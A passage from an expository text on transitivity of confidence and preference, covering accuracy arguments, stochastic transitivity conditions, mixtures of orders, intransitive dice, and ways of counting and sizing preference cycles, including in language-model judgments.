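Branden Fitelson and David McCarthy proposed such an argument in 2014, and Raidl and Spohn (2020) set it out step by step in *An Accuracy Argument in Favor of Ranking Theory*. A set of comparisons is perfectly accurate if it ranks every true proposition above every false one. When one proposition in a pair is true and the other false, Fitelson and McCarthy assign a penalty of 0 for ranking the truth above the falsehood, 1 for ranking them equal, and 2 for ranking the falsehood above the truth. If both are true or both are false, no ranking is penalized.

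The penalty for the worst mistake is set at 2 so that following one's own probabilities does not increase the expected penalty. Suppose a contestant has credences of 0.5 in door a and 0.3 in door b. Ranking a above b has an expected penalty of 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, because it is a mistake only if the car is behind b. The expected penalty is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 for ranking the doors equal and 2 × 0.5 = 1 for ranking b above a. If the credences were equal, all three answers would have the same expected penalty. A penalty below 2 would make a strict ranking better than a tie even with equal credences, and a penalty above 2 would sometimes make a tie better than ranking the more probable door first.

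A ranking's inaccuracy in each possible situation is the sum of the penalties for all its pairs. One ranking dominates another if it is at least as accurate in every situation and more accurate in some. Fitelson and McCarthy hold that a rational agent's ranking should not be dominated. They proved that a ranking is undominated if it fits a probability function that gives every possible situation a nonzero probability. However, a ranking can also be undominated without fitting a probability function.

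Dempster-Shafer belief functions require only a weaker form of quasi-additivity, which applies when one of the two propositions being compared implies the other. For example, if "a or b" is more likely than b, then "a, b or c" must be more likely than "b or c". Any complete and transitive ranking that meets this condition, and never ranks a proposition above one that it implies, fits a belief function. Such a function can assign weight to a group of outcomes without dividing it among them. Suppose someone has evidence of weight 0.6 that the car is behind a or b, and no other evidence that distinguishes the doors. Their degree of belief is 0 for each single door, 0.6 for "a or b", and 0 for "b or c". This ranking is transitive but violates de Finetti's quasi-additivity, because doors a and c are tied and adding b to both breaks the tie.

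The argument defines a confidence ranking as transitive and complete. Raidl and Spohn remark that nobody has disputed transitivity for such rankings, though they regard completeness as a strong assumption. The argument compares transitive rankings only with one another, so it does not show that an agent should have one.

The penalties themselves don't rule out a cycle. For the three comparisons between single doors, they add up as follows.

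| Comparisons | Car behind a | Car behind b | Car behind c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a above b above c | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| all three tied | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| a above b, b above c, c above a | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Each pair contributes 2 points across the three situations, however the agent ranks it, so every set of answers totals 6 and none dominates another. The cycle is still not dominated when the other propositions about the doors are included, if the agent ranks those by how many doors they cover. Every answer, including those in the cycle, then has the lowest possible expected penalty for someone with equal credences in the three doors. A set of answers that dominated these would need a lower expected penalty, which is impossible. On this measure, a cycle can be exactly as accurate as a three-way tie.

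The weaker conclusions also depend on how we measure accuracy. Raidl and Spohn propose a measure that rewards correct comparisons as well as penalising wrong ones. It favours Spohn's ranking functions, which grade disbelief by whole numbers, over probabilities. Fitelson had shown that rankings derived from those functions can be dominated on the original measure. Raidl and Spohn conclude that accuracy alone cannot settle which model of belief is right, though their alternative also assumes transitivity.

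### Gaps and near-ties

Some models of belief require transitivity of "at least as likely as" but not of every relation defined from it. Suppose an urn contains ten balls, and we know only that between three and seven of them are black. An imprecise credence represents this opinion with a set of probability functions, which give drawing a black ball a probability of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 respectively. On this model, an agent finds X at least as likely as Y if every function in the set gives X at least as high a probability as Y.

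This relation is transitive. If every function puts X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, then every function puts X at least as high as Z. The agent must therefore find X at least as likely as Z, even if other comparisons are missing, which is more than the argument from bets required. But Dubois, Fargier and Prade (2013) point out in *Comparative uncertainty, belief functions and accepted beliefs* that incomparability need not be transitive. Suppose one coin has a 0.5 chance of heads and another has a 0.55 chance. The functions disagree about whether a black ball is more likely than heads on the first coin, and they also disagree about the second coin. A black ball is therefore incomparable with both results, although heads is more likely on the second coin than on the first. This pattern is as harmless here as it was with the careers in law and music.

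Models that compare orders of magnitude can have near-ties that are not transitive. *A Unified Framework for Order-of-Magnitude Confidence Relations* (Dubois and Fargier, 2012) describes a rule that first removes whatever two propositions have in common and then compares the most plausible outcome left on each side. Suppose doors a and b are equally plausible and door c is far less so. Then "a or c" is tied with b, because c is negligible beside a. Door b is also tied with a. But "a or c" is strictly more likely than a, because removing a from both sides leaves c on one side and nothing on the other.

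Strict comparisons remain transitive under this rule, so it produces no strict cycles. The rule also treats small possibilities as negligible beside large ones and keeps shared outcomes from affecting a comparison. Dubois and Fargier report that a complete and transitive relation can have both features only in special cases, such as four outcomes with probabilities of 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15, where each outcome is more probable than all the less probable ones combined. In other cases, near-ties under this rule are therefore not transitive.

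### Plausibility and belief revision

Belief revision theory describes how a person should change what they accept as true when they learn something new. In its standard form, an agent ranks possible worlds by plausibility and accepts whatever is true in all the most plausible ones. If the car is most plausibly behind door a, next most plausibly behind b and least plausibly behind c, the agent accepts that it is behind a. After learning that it isn't, the agent accepts that it is behind b, because that is true in the most plausible worlds that remain.

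A proposition is as plausible as the most plausible world in which it is true, so the ranking of worlds also ranks propositions. Both rankings are transitive by construction. If the worlds formed a cycle, with a more plausible than b, b more plausible than c, and c more plausible than a, no world would be the most plausible and the model could not determine what the agent should accept.

An agent's revisions might still fail to fit any such ranking. Someone told only that the car is behind a or b might conclude that it is behind a. The same person might conclude b if told only that it is behind b or c, and c if told only that it is behind a or c. These conclusions form a cycle, even though the person never compared two propositions directly.

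Learning does not create cycles in an agent's comparisons of confidence if the agent follows the rule that Eva defends. After learning e, the agent compares p with q as they previously compared "e and p" with "e and q". Each new comparison matches an old one, so if the old comparisons were transitive, the new ones are too.

### Evidence that does not carry over

Some relations defined with probabilities are not transitive, even for a perfectly coherent agent. Two examples are evidential support and the relation between two random quantities when one will probably exceed the other. In one common sense, evidence E supports a hypothesis H if learning E makes H more probable. In an example from *Confirmation, Transitivity, and Moore*, being an academic philosopher makes it more probable that someone has a doctorate, and having a doctorate makes it more probable that someone is well paid, but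 it doesn't follow that being an academic philosopher makes it more probable that someone is well paid.

Support is not transitive, as an example with a fair die shows. Learning that the roll was 1 raises the probability of "3 or less" from 1/2 to 1, and learning that it was 3 or less raises the probability of "2 or 3" from 1/3 to 2/3. But learning that it was 1 lowers the probability of "2 or 3" to zero. The same probability function ranks the three propositions transitively: from most to least probable, they are "3 or less", "2 or 3" and "1". Support is a different relation because it depends on how much one proposition changes the probability of another, not on which of the two is more probable.

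Evidence can support one hypothesis without supporting another, even when the first logically implies the second. At a zoo, seeing an animal that looks like a zebra supports the hypothesis that it is a zebra, which implies that it is not a mule disguised to look like one. Yet the sight also makes it slightly more probable that the animal is a disguised mule, because a disguised mule would look the same.

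Support does carry over if the evidence bears on the final hypothesis only through the intermediate one, meaning that once we know whether the intermediate hypothesis is true, learning the evidence does not change the probability of the final one. It is also enough that learning the evidence at that point does not lower this probability. The die example violates even this weaker condition, because given that the roll was 3 or less, learning that it was a 1 lowers the probability of "2 or 3" from 2/3 to zero. An agent whose probabilities meet either condition is incoherent if they accept both links in a chain of support but reject the conclusion. If neither condition holds, the two links alone do not settle whether the evidence supports the final hypothesis.

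## Conditions for answers that vary from trial to trial

The agent in the earlier example picks A over B on 70% of trials and B over C on 60%. Three standard conditions set different minimums for p(A,C), the proportion of trials on which it should pick A over C. All three apply whenever p(A,B) and p(B,C) are at least 1/2.

| Condition | Minimum for p(A,C) | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity (WST) | 1/2 | 0.5 |
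| Moderate stochastic transitivity (MST) | the smaller of p(A,B) and p(B,C) | 0.6 |
| Strong stochastic transitivity (SST) | the larger of p(A,B) and p(B,C) | 0.7 |

An agent satisfies one of these conditions if the condition holds for every triad, no matter which items we label A, B and C. SST implies MST, and MST implies WST.

WST depends only on which item the agent picks more often. It holds when the relation A ≽ B, defined as p(A,B) being at least 1/2, is transitive. MST and SST also depend on the sizes of the probabilities, so they are harder to satisfy by chance. If we chose the three probabilities in a triad at random, WST would hold three-quarters of the time, since a quarter of the possible patterns are cycles. MST also requires that the probability of choosing the top item over the bottom one not be the smallest of the three, and would hold half the time. SST requires that probability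 to be the largest, and would hold a quarter of the time.

*Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) gives an example from an experiment on snacks. Participants chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61% of the time. These figures satisfy WST and MST but not SST, which would require the last to be at least 84%.

### One ranking with noise

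SST follows if the agent has a single fixed ranking of the items and its answers vary only because of noise. In a single-ranking noise model, each item X has a fixed score u(X). On each trial the agent adds a random error to each of the two scores and picks the item with the higher total. The errors are independent and all come from the same distribution.

The agent picks A over B when the error for B exceeds the error for A by less than u(A) − u(B). Since every error has the same distribution, the difference between two errors also has the same distribution for every pair of items. There is therefore one increasing function F such that, for every pair,

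p(A,B) = F(u(A) − u(B))

Two items with equal scores each have a probability of 1/2 of being chosen. If p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both at least 1/2, then A scores at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C. The score gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, so it is at least as large as either. Because F is increasing, p(A,C) is at least as large as both p(A,B) and p(B,C), as SST requires.

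The two best-known models of this kind differ only in the shape of F. In the Bradley-Terry model, p(A,B) = 1/(1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B))), so the odds multiply. Odds of 7 to 3 for A over B and 3 to 2 for B over C imply odds of 7 to 2 for A over C, a probability of about 78%. The standard Thurstone model uses normally distributed errors with equal variance and gives almost the same figure.

The weaker conditions allow the amount of noise to depend on the pair. As Si points out, two laptops that differ only in colour are easy to compare, while two with different operating systems, speeds and storage are hard to compare, even if one is clearly better. We can represent this by dividing the gap in scores by a number c(A,B) for the difficulty of the comparison, so that

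p(A,B) = F((u(A) − u(B)) / c(A,B))

If the difficulty of each pair can be any positive number, the scores determine which item the agent picks more often but not how much more often, so only WST follows. MST also follows if difficulty behaves like distance, so that comparing A with C is never harder than the other two comparisons combined. If A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, while the difficulty of comparing them is at most the sum of the other two difficulties. The ratio of gap to difficulty for A and C is therefore at least as high as the lower of the other two ratios.

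*Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) notes that this moderate model includes several familiar ones, such as Amos Tversky's elimination by aspects, in which a person repeatedly picks a feature and discards the options that lack it. The extra generality makes it harder to estimate choice probabilities from limited data. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) proves that SST allows increasingly accurate estimates as the number of items grows, whereas MST and WST are too permissive for meaningful estimation.

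The snack data might therefore mean that KitKat and fruit snacks are hard to compare. But the percentages come from many people, who may simply have different tastes. Si shows that the following population would produce exactly the same figures, even if nobody ever hesitated or made a mistake:

- 58% rank KitKat first, then M&M's, then fruit snacks.
- 23% rank fruit snacks first, then KitKat, then M&M's.
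- 16% rank fruit snacks first, then M&M's, then KitKat.
- 3% rank KitKat first, then fruit snacks, then M&M's.

In this experiment and another on how similar images look, Si found that differences between people explained the violations of SST well without any differences in difficulty.

### Many rankings

One person's ranking can also change from trial to trial. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine a student who regularly offers his adviser a choice of two meeting places. She always picks the place closer to where she is teaching that day. She teaches next to the alumni centre (A) on Mondays, the library (B) on Wednesdays and the coffee shop (C) on Fridays, and ranks the places by distance as ABC, BCA and CAB. As a result, two times out of three, she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, which looks irrational to someone who doesn't know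 her reason.

Each of these rankings is transitive, but A comes before B on Monday and Friday, B before C on Monday and Wednesday, and C before A on Wednesday and Friday, so the majorities form a cycle. The adviser therefore violates WST even though she follows a ranking every time she chooses. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same pattern among voters in 1785.

The adviser's choices fit a mixture of orders, a model in which the agent draws one order of the items at random on each trial and chooses by it. The orders can have any probabilities, but the model still limits the agent's possible patterns of answers. Three items have six possible orders, and we can count how many of the three comparisons in a cycle each order agrees with.

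| Order | A over B | B over C | C over A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| ACB | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| BAC | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| BCA | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| CAB | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| CBA | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Every order has a total of 1 or 2, because a total of 3 or 0 would be a cycle. In a mixture, the sum of the three choice probabilities is an average of these totals, so it must lie between 1 and 2:

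1 ≤ p(A,B) + p(B,C) + p(C,A) ≤ 2

If an agent picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, the triangle inequality requires only that the agent pick A over C at least 30% of the time.

The limit is stricter when the first two probabilities are high. Regenwetter and colleagues describe a second adviser who picks A over B and B over C 90% of the time each, and A over C 70% of the time. His majority choices are transitive, but no mixture of rankings fits them all. Any ranking that puts C above A must also put B above A or C above B, and he makes each of those choices only 10% of the time. A mixture of rankings would therefore have him pick C over A at most 20% of the time, but he does so 30% of the time.

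Neither WST nor the mixture condition implies the other, as two cases from Wasson and colleagues show. If p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both 1 and p(A,C) is 1/2, WST holds, but no mixture fits. Every ranking in the mixture would have to put A above B and B above C, so p(A,C) would have to be 1. If p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both 0.6 and p(A,C) is 0.4, WST fails, but a mixture can fit. For example, it can use the order BCA 40% of the time and ABC, CAB and ACB 20% of the time each.

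MST does imply the triangle inequality. If p(A,C) is at least as large as the smaller of p(A,B) and p(B,C), then p(A,B) + p(B,C) − p(A,C) is at most the larger of p(A,B) and p(B,C), which can't exceed 1. Adding 1 to both sides gives the upper limit in the triangle inequality. The lower limit holds because p(A,B) and p(B,C) are each at least 1/2.

In *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober recommend abandoning WST as a model of transitive individual preferences, because it treats changing preferences as intransitive. The triangle inequality avoids that mistake but can miss real cycles, as Birnbaum and Gutierrez had pointed out in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (2007). For example, suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A on half of all occasions, and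 has the reverse cycle on the other half. All three choice probabilities are then 1/2, which satisfies the triangle inequality and even SST. Birnbaum and Gutierrez therefore recommend examining each person's combination of answers as well as the overall percentages.

### More than five items

With three items, we can treat p(A,B), p(B,C) and p(C,A) as the coordinates of a point in a cube. Six corners represent the possible orders. ABC, for example, is (1, 1, 0). The other two corners, (1, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 0), represent the two cycles. Every mixture is a weighted average of the six orders, so the mixtures fill the part of the cube that remains after we slice off the two cyclic corners. The triangle inequality defines the two cuts.

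For larger sets of items, mathematicians call the corresponding shape the linear ordering polytope. It has one dimension for each pair of items and one corner for each order, so five items give 10 dimensions and 120 corners. A set of choice probabilities fits some mixture of orders exactly when it lies in the polytope. According to *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* (2015), Dridi proved in 1980 that checking the triangle inequality for every triad is enough to establish this for up to five items, but not for more.

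Suppose a diner chooses between two dishes at a time from a set of three soups and three desserts, and each soup is matched with a different dessert. The diner tosses a coin between a soup and its matching dessert, between any two soups, and between any two desserts. In every other pair, they always choose the dessert. Every triad satisfies the triangle inequality, but no mixture of orders fits these choices.

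To see why, suppose one order put soup 1 above dessert 1 and soup 2 above dessert 2. The diner always picks dessert 1 over soup 2 and dessert 2 over soup 1, so the order would also have to match those choices. It would then put soup 1 above dessert 1, dessert 1 above soup 2, soup 2 above dessert 2, and dessert 2 above soup 1, which is a cycle. Each order can therefore put at most one soup above its partner, so the probabilities of picking each soup over its partner can add up to at most 1, but for this diner they add up to 1.5.

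Conditions that exclude patterns like this one are called fence inequalities, and other kinds of conditions appear as the number of items grows. Davis-Stober, Doignon and colleagues (2017) report in *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* that the complete list of conditions is known only for up to seven items. With eight items, the polytope has 40,320 corners and at least 488,602,996 faces, and each face corresponds to a separate inequality.

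Researchers can test whether a point lies inside the polytope without listing its faces. For example, a computer can search for weights on the orders that reproduce the choice probabilities. Davis-Stober and colleagues use a more compact method that represents each order as a path through a network and a mixture as a flow divided among the paths.

For up to six items, any choice probabilities that satisfy SST also fit a mixture of orders. Si gives a counterexample with seven. Suppose the agent nearly always picks the lower-numbered item if the numbers differ by three or more, but picks it only slightly more than half the time if they differ by one or two. This satisfies SST, since the probability of picking the lower-numbered item never falls as the gap grows. But no mixture of orders fits. In the limiting case, the agent picks the lower-numbered item always or exactly half the time. Any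 order that puts item 4 above item 2 must then also put item 1 above item 2, because item 1 is always above item 4. Each happens on half the trials, so they must happen on the same trials. Similar links among the seven items require item 5 to be both above and below item 4 on the same trials. The contradiction remains if the probabilities are close enough to these limiting values.

SST is therefore weaker than the noise models from which we derived it. In those models, we can imagine that the agent draws an error for every item on each trial. These draws produce a complete ranking, so the models' choice probabilities always fit a mixture of orders.

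### Random utility and strong transitivity

In a random utility model, the utility of each item varies from trial to trial, and the agent picks the item with the higher utility. In the broad sense, the utilities can have any joint distribution that rules out ties. Each draw of utilities ranks the items, and we can represent any ranking with utilities. Random utility models in this sense are therefore equivalent to mixtures of orders, as H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak showed in 1960. The choices of the adviser with three teaching days fit a random utility model, although they violate even WST.

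Not all random utility models satisfy SST. This is easy to overlook because many researchers use "random utility" for models with fixed scores and added noise. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, write that all random utility models satisfy SST. This is correct under their definition, which requires independent, identically distributed noise.

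SST can fail even when the scores are fixed and the errors are independent. Suppose A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 for A and B but 4 for C. Then p(A,B) is about 0.92, p(B,C) is 0.60 and p(A,C) is 0.69. A reliably beats B because both have small errors, but C's large errors make any comparison with C uncertain, so p(A,C) is lower than p(A,B).

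A violation of SST is therefore evidence against a single ranking with identically distributed noise, but not against random utility models in general. The alternative that Chawla and colleagues propose, a mixture of several Bradley-Terry models, is also a random utility model in the broad sense.

### Which quantity is probably larger

The same distinction matters for beliefs about uncertain quantities. Consider three fair dice, each with three different numbers that appear on two faces each:

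- Die A has 2, 4 and 9.
- Die B has 1, 6 and 8.
- Die C has 3, 5 and 7.

When we roll A and B, there are nine equally likely pairs of numbers. A wins in five of them, because its 2 and 4 each beat B's 1, and its 9 beats all three of B's numbers. B also has a 5/9 probability of beating C, and C has a 5/9 probability of beating A. A person who knows all this should have a credence of 5/9 that A will beat B, that B will beat C, and that C will beat A.

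These credences are coherent because they come from a single probability function. They also don't violate transitivity of comparative confidence, which applies to propositions. The three propositions "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A" are equally probable, so the person is equally confident of each. The relation "probably shows a higher number than" does form a cycle, but it holds between dice rather than propositions.

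WST is the wrong test of whether such credences are coherent, because it would count this cycle as a violation. The triangle inequality still applies, because every roll of the three dice puts them in some order. The 27 equally likely rolls produce the order BCA eight times, ABC, ACB and CAB five times each, and BAC and CBA twice each. The credences are therefore a mixture of orders, and their sum of 5/3 lies between 1 and 2, as the inequality requires. Credences of 0.7 in each of the three propositions would sum to 2.1, and no beliefs about how the dice might land could justify them.

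The same reasoning applies to the factual questions that Chawla and colleagues put to language models, such as which of two American cities has more people or which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. An agent unsure of three cities' populations can coherently think that the first is probably larger than the second, the second probably larger than the third, and the third probably larger than the first. But its credences must fit some mixture of the six ways to order the cities by size, assuming that no two have exactly the same population. With more than five cities, checking each triad is not enough to show that the credences lie inside the linear ordering polytope, which is the set of pairwise probabilities that mixtures of orderings can produce.

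How often such cycles arise depends on the kind of uncertainty. *Intransitive Dice* (2013) examines six-sided dice with numbers from 1 to 6 that add up to 21. Excluding sets with ties, 577 of the 2,333 possible sets of three dice, about a quarter, form a cycle. Polymath (2022) proves in *The probability that a random triple of dice is transitive* that the share approaches a quarter as similar dice get more sides. When the dice have many sides, knowing that A beats B and B beats C therefore gives almost no information about whether A beats C.

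These cycles become very slight because, in almost every pair of dice, each die beats the other with a probability close to 1/2. *Intransitive dice tournament is not quasirandom* (2020) also describes a result that cycles among three dice become rare as the number of faces grows, if the faces come from a non-uniform continuous distribution and the dice again have equal totals. The possibility of coherent cycles therefore does not mean we should expect them in every set of uncertain quantities.

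To apply the triangle inequality to beliefs, a researcher needs the agent's credences, not just its choices. Suppose we ask someone which die in each pair will probably show the higher number. If they know the odds, they will always pick A over B, B over C, and C over A. Their choice probabilities add up to 3, which violates the triangle inequality, even though every answer is correct and their credences are coherent.

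## Counting violations and measuring their size

Suppose an agent chooses between four items, two at a time. The table shows the probability that it picks the row item over the column item, and the last column shows each row's average.

| | A | B | C | D | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.70 |
| **B** | 0.2 | | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.57 |
| **C** | 0.6 | 0.3 | | 0.6 | 0.50 |
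| **D** | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | | 0.23 |

The agent usually picks A over B, B over C, and C over A, which is a cycle. It usually picks each of these over D, so the three triads that include D are transitive. One of the four triads is cyclic, a violation rate of 25%. An agent that tossed a coin for every pair would have the same rate on average.

### Cyclic triads and the consistency coefficient

We can inspect every triad of four items by hand, but 50 items form 19,600 triads. Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith showed in 1940 how to count the cyclic ones using only the number of wins for each item. A transitive triad has one top item, which beats both of the others, and a cyclic triad has none. An item that beats w others is the top item in w(w − 1)/2 triads, one for each pair of items it beats. The sum of these numbers over all items is the number of transitive triads, and the rest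 are cyclic. In the table, A, B and C each beat two items and D beats none, so A, B and C are each the top item in one triad. Three of the four triads are therefore transitive and one is cyclic.

Kendall and Babington Smith turned the count into a consistency coefficient by dividing the number of cyclic triads by the largest number possible and subtracting the result from 1. For n items, the maximum is (n³ − 4n)/24 if n is even and (n³ − n)/24 if n is odd. Four items can have at most two cyclic triads, so this agent's coefficient is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. A coefficient of 1 means that the majority choices form a ranking, and 0 means that they contain the maximum number of cyclic triads.

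The coefficient is hard to interpret without the number of items. With four items, coin tosses would also give a coefficient of 0.5 on average, so our agent did no better than chance. With 50 items, coin tosses produce an average of 4,900 cyclic triads out of a maximum of 5,200, for a coefficient of about 0.06. An agent that scored 0.5 on 50 items would have cycles in 13% of triads, about half the rate expected by chance.

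### What to divide by

Researchers also divide the number of violations by different things. The same four items can have a violation rate of 25%, 33% or 100%.

| Unit | Violations in the table | Rate | Rate from coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All triads | 1 of 4 | 25% | 25% |
| Triads whose first two comparisons form a chain | 1 of 3 | 33% | 50% |
| Whole sets of four items | 1 of 1 | 100% | 62.5% |

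The second row counts only triads whose first two comparisons run in the same direction, because transitivity constrains the third comparison only in those cases. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, use this denominator for twelve language models choosing between investment portfolios. They label the portfolios in each triad a, b and c in advance, and score the triad only if the model prefers a to b and b to c, or c to b and b to a. If we label our items alphabetically, the triad of A, C and D is excluded because C beats both A and D.

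Every cyclic triad qualifies under this rule, but a transitive triad qualifies only if b is its middle item. With random labels, a third of transitive triads qualify, so a failure rate of 5% over all triads becomes about 14% over qualifying triads. Buchanan and Foster's models passed between 85.7% and 100% of the triads scored. A failure rate of 14% is well below the 50% expected from coin tosses, but we can't compare it directly with a failure rate over all triads.

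The third row records whether a set of items contains any cycle. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning with Logic*, sample up to 1,000 sets of a chosen size and report the share without a cycle. This share tends to fall as the sets get larger, because a larger set has more places for a cycle to occur. If coin tosses decided every comparison, 75% of three-item sets, 37.5% of four-item sets and about 12% of five-item sets would be free of cycles. When GPT-3.5 compared summaries for coherence, 82.5% of the five-item sets were free of cycles. A five-item set with a cycle has between one and five cyclic triads out of ten, so between about 2% and 9% of all triads must have been cyclic.

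In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four language models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents, which gives 56 triads per document. When the models judged coherence, 0.8% to 4.1% of triads were cyclic, depending on the model, but a third to a half of the documents had at least one cycle. When one model judged fluency, two-thirds of the documents had at least one.

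Together, the two rates show how the cycles are distributed. For Llama 3.1 70B, 0.8% of triads were cyclic, or about 0.45 per document. A third of its documents had a cycle, so its few cycles were spread fairly thinly. Mistral Small averaged about 2.3 cyclic triads per document, but half of its documents had none, and in the worst document 17 of the 56 triads were cyclic. Choosing by coin toss would produce 14 on average, and the maximum for eight items is 20.

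Researchers can also calculate the violation rate for only the triads that include a particular item. This can show that a model is unusually inconsistent about that item, which the overall rate cannot. In Chawla and colleagues' test of which American city has more people, 5.7% of DeepSeek-R1 14B's triads violated SST, but 13.8% of the triads that included Denver did.

### The size of a violation

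The triangle inequality gives one measure of size. For A, B and C the sum is

p(A,B) + p(B,C) + p(C,A) = 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6 = 2.1

The largest sum that a mixture of orders allows is 2, so the excess is 0.1. The three probabilities would have to fall by 0.1 in total for a mixture to be possible. If the agent had a complete pattern of three answers on each occasion, we can also use the excess to calculate the minimum share of occasions on which that pattern was cyclic. A transitive pattern counts for at most 2 and the cycle for 3, so an average of 2.1 requires the cycle on at least 10% of occasions. The other three triads have sums of 1.1, 1.5 and 1.7, so they have no excess.

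SST gives a stricter measure. Chawla and colleagues sort the items by their average probability of winning, which they call the Borda count after a voting method that scores candidates in the same way. They then take each triad in that order. If the items in order are i, j and k, the deficit is

max(p(i,j), p(j,k)) − p(i,k)

or zero if this is negative. In our table the Borda order is A, B, C, D.

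| Triad | Larger of the first two probabilities | First item over last | Deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A, B, D | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| A, C, D | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B, C, D | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0 |

The mean deficit is 0.1 over all four triads and 0.4 over the one that violates SST. A paper that reports a mean deficit needs to specify whether the mean covers all triads or only those that violate SST.

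Sorting the items simplifies the calculation but can miss violations. The agent picks C over A 60% of the time and A over D 90% of the time, so SST requires it to pick C over D at least 90% of the time. It does so only 60% of the time, a deficit of 0.3. Sorting leaves out this test because C ranks below A, even though the agent picks C over A more often than not. The order also affects the size of the deficit in the cyclic triad, which is 0.4 if we start from A but 0.5 if we start from B or C. If we use the order that gives the largest deficit for each triad, two of the four triads violate SST and the mean deficit over all triads doubles to 0.2.

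Estimating the probabilities from a limited number of trials tends to inflate the mean deficit, because chance can create a deficit in a triad that truly satisfies SST but can't create a negative one to offset it. Chawla and colleagues therefore subtract the mean deficit found in simulations of a single ranking with noise. They also use these simulations to test for significance. With the wording and order of the question held fixed, the typical remaining excess was 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations and 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on dilemmas about whom a driverless car should sacrifice.

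### Why the rate and the size can disagree

The rate depends only on which side of 1/2 each probability falls. If we change p(A,C) in the table from 0.4 to 0.49, the cycle remains and the rate is still 25%, although the Borda-order deficit for A, B and C falls from 0.4 to 0.31. If we then raise p(A,C) to 0.51, the cycle disappears and the rate drops to zero, but the deficit falls only to 0.29.

The average size has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't distinguish many slight violations from a few large ones. DeepSeek-R1's average excess deficit on city populations was about 0.017, which could mean a deficit of 0.017 in every triad, or 0.3 in about 6% of triads and none in the rest. The 5.7% rate suggests something closer to the second, though the two figures come from slightly different versions of the data. Slight deficits in every triad would rarely change which city the model names,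 but large deficits in a few triads would mean that its answers about some cities are unreliable.

A study should therefore report both how often violations occur and how large they are, with the denominator for each. It also helps to report the mean size among violating triads separately, since the mean over all triads combines frequency and size.

### The fewest reversals

We could instead count the fewest majority choices we would have to reverse to remove every cycle. If we draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison, the smallest set of arrows we could reverse to remove every cycle is called a minimum feedback arc set. In our table, such a set has one arrow, and reversing the agent's choice of C over A produces the ranking A, B, C, D.

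The minimum number of reversals needed to remove all cycles can differ greatly from the number of cyclic triads. Suppose an agent ranks six items from 1 (best) to 6 and follows the ranking in every comparison except that it picks item 6 over item 1. Items 1 and 6 form a cycle with each of the four items between them, so there are four cyclic triads, but one reversal removes them all. Suppose another agent has four groups of three items, always prefers items in earlier groups to items in later ones, and has a cycle within each group. It also has four cyclic triads, but removing them takes four reversals. The first agent's cycles may all come from one mistake, while the second agent's are four separate inconsistencies.

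More than one set of reversals can tie for the fewest. We could also remove the cycle in our table by reversing A over B, which gives the ranking B, C, A, D, or B over C, which gives C, A, B, D. Weighting each reversal by its probability's distance from 1/2 breaks the tie in favor of reversing C over A. That preference has a probability of 0.6, while the other two have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7.

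Finding a minimum feedback arc set is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and the calculation can be very slow for large sets of items. Gupta and Kumar could solve it exactly because they had only eight summaries at a time. They also tested whether the repaired rankings agreed better with human rankings of the summaries than rankings based on a simple count of wins did. The repair improved agreement for one of the four models, made no difference for two and reduced agreement for the fourth. They attribute this to how few cycles there were to repair. The minimum number of reversals measures only how close the answers are to a ranking, and that ranking may still be wrong.

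### Separating the ranking from the cycle

Counting reversals ignores how strongly the agent prefers one item to another. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) proposed a method, now known as HodgeRank, that splits the strength of each preference into a part that fits a ranking and a cyclic part that doesn't. We first give each pair a margin, such as p(A,B) − p(B,A). We then choose one score per item to minimise the sum of squared errors between the score differences and the margins. The remaining errors are the cyclic part.

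If the agent has compared every pair and we weight the pairs equally, an item's score is its total margin divided by the number of items. In our table the scores are 0.3 for A, 0.1 for B, 0 for C and −0.4 for D. These scores rank the items in the same order as the Borda count.

| Pair | Margin | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| B over C | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
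| A over C | −0.2 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| A over D | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| B over D | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| C over D | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |

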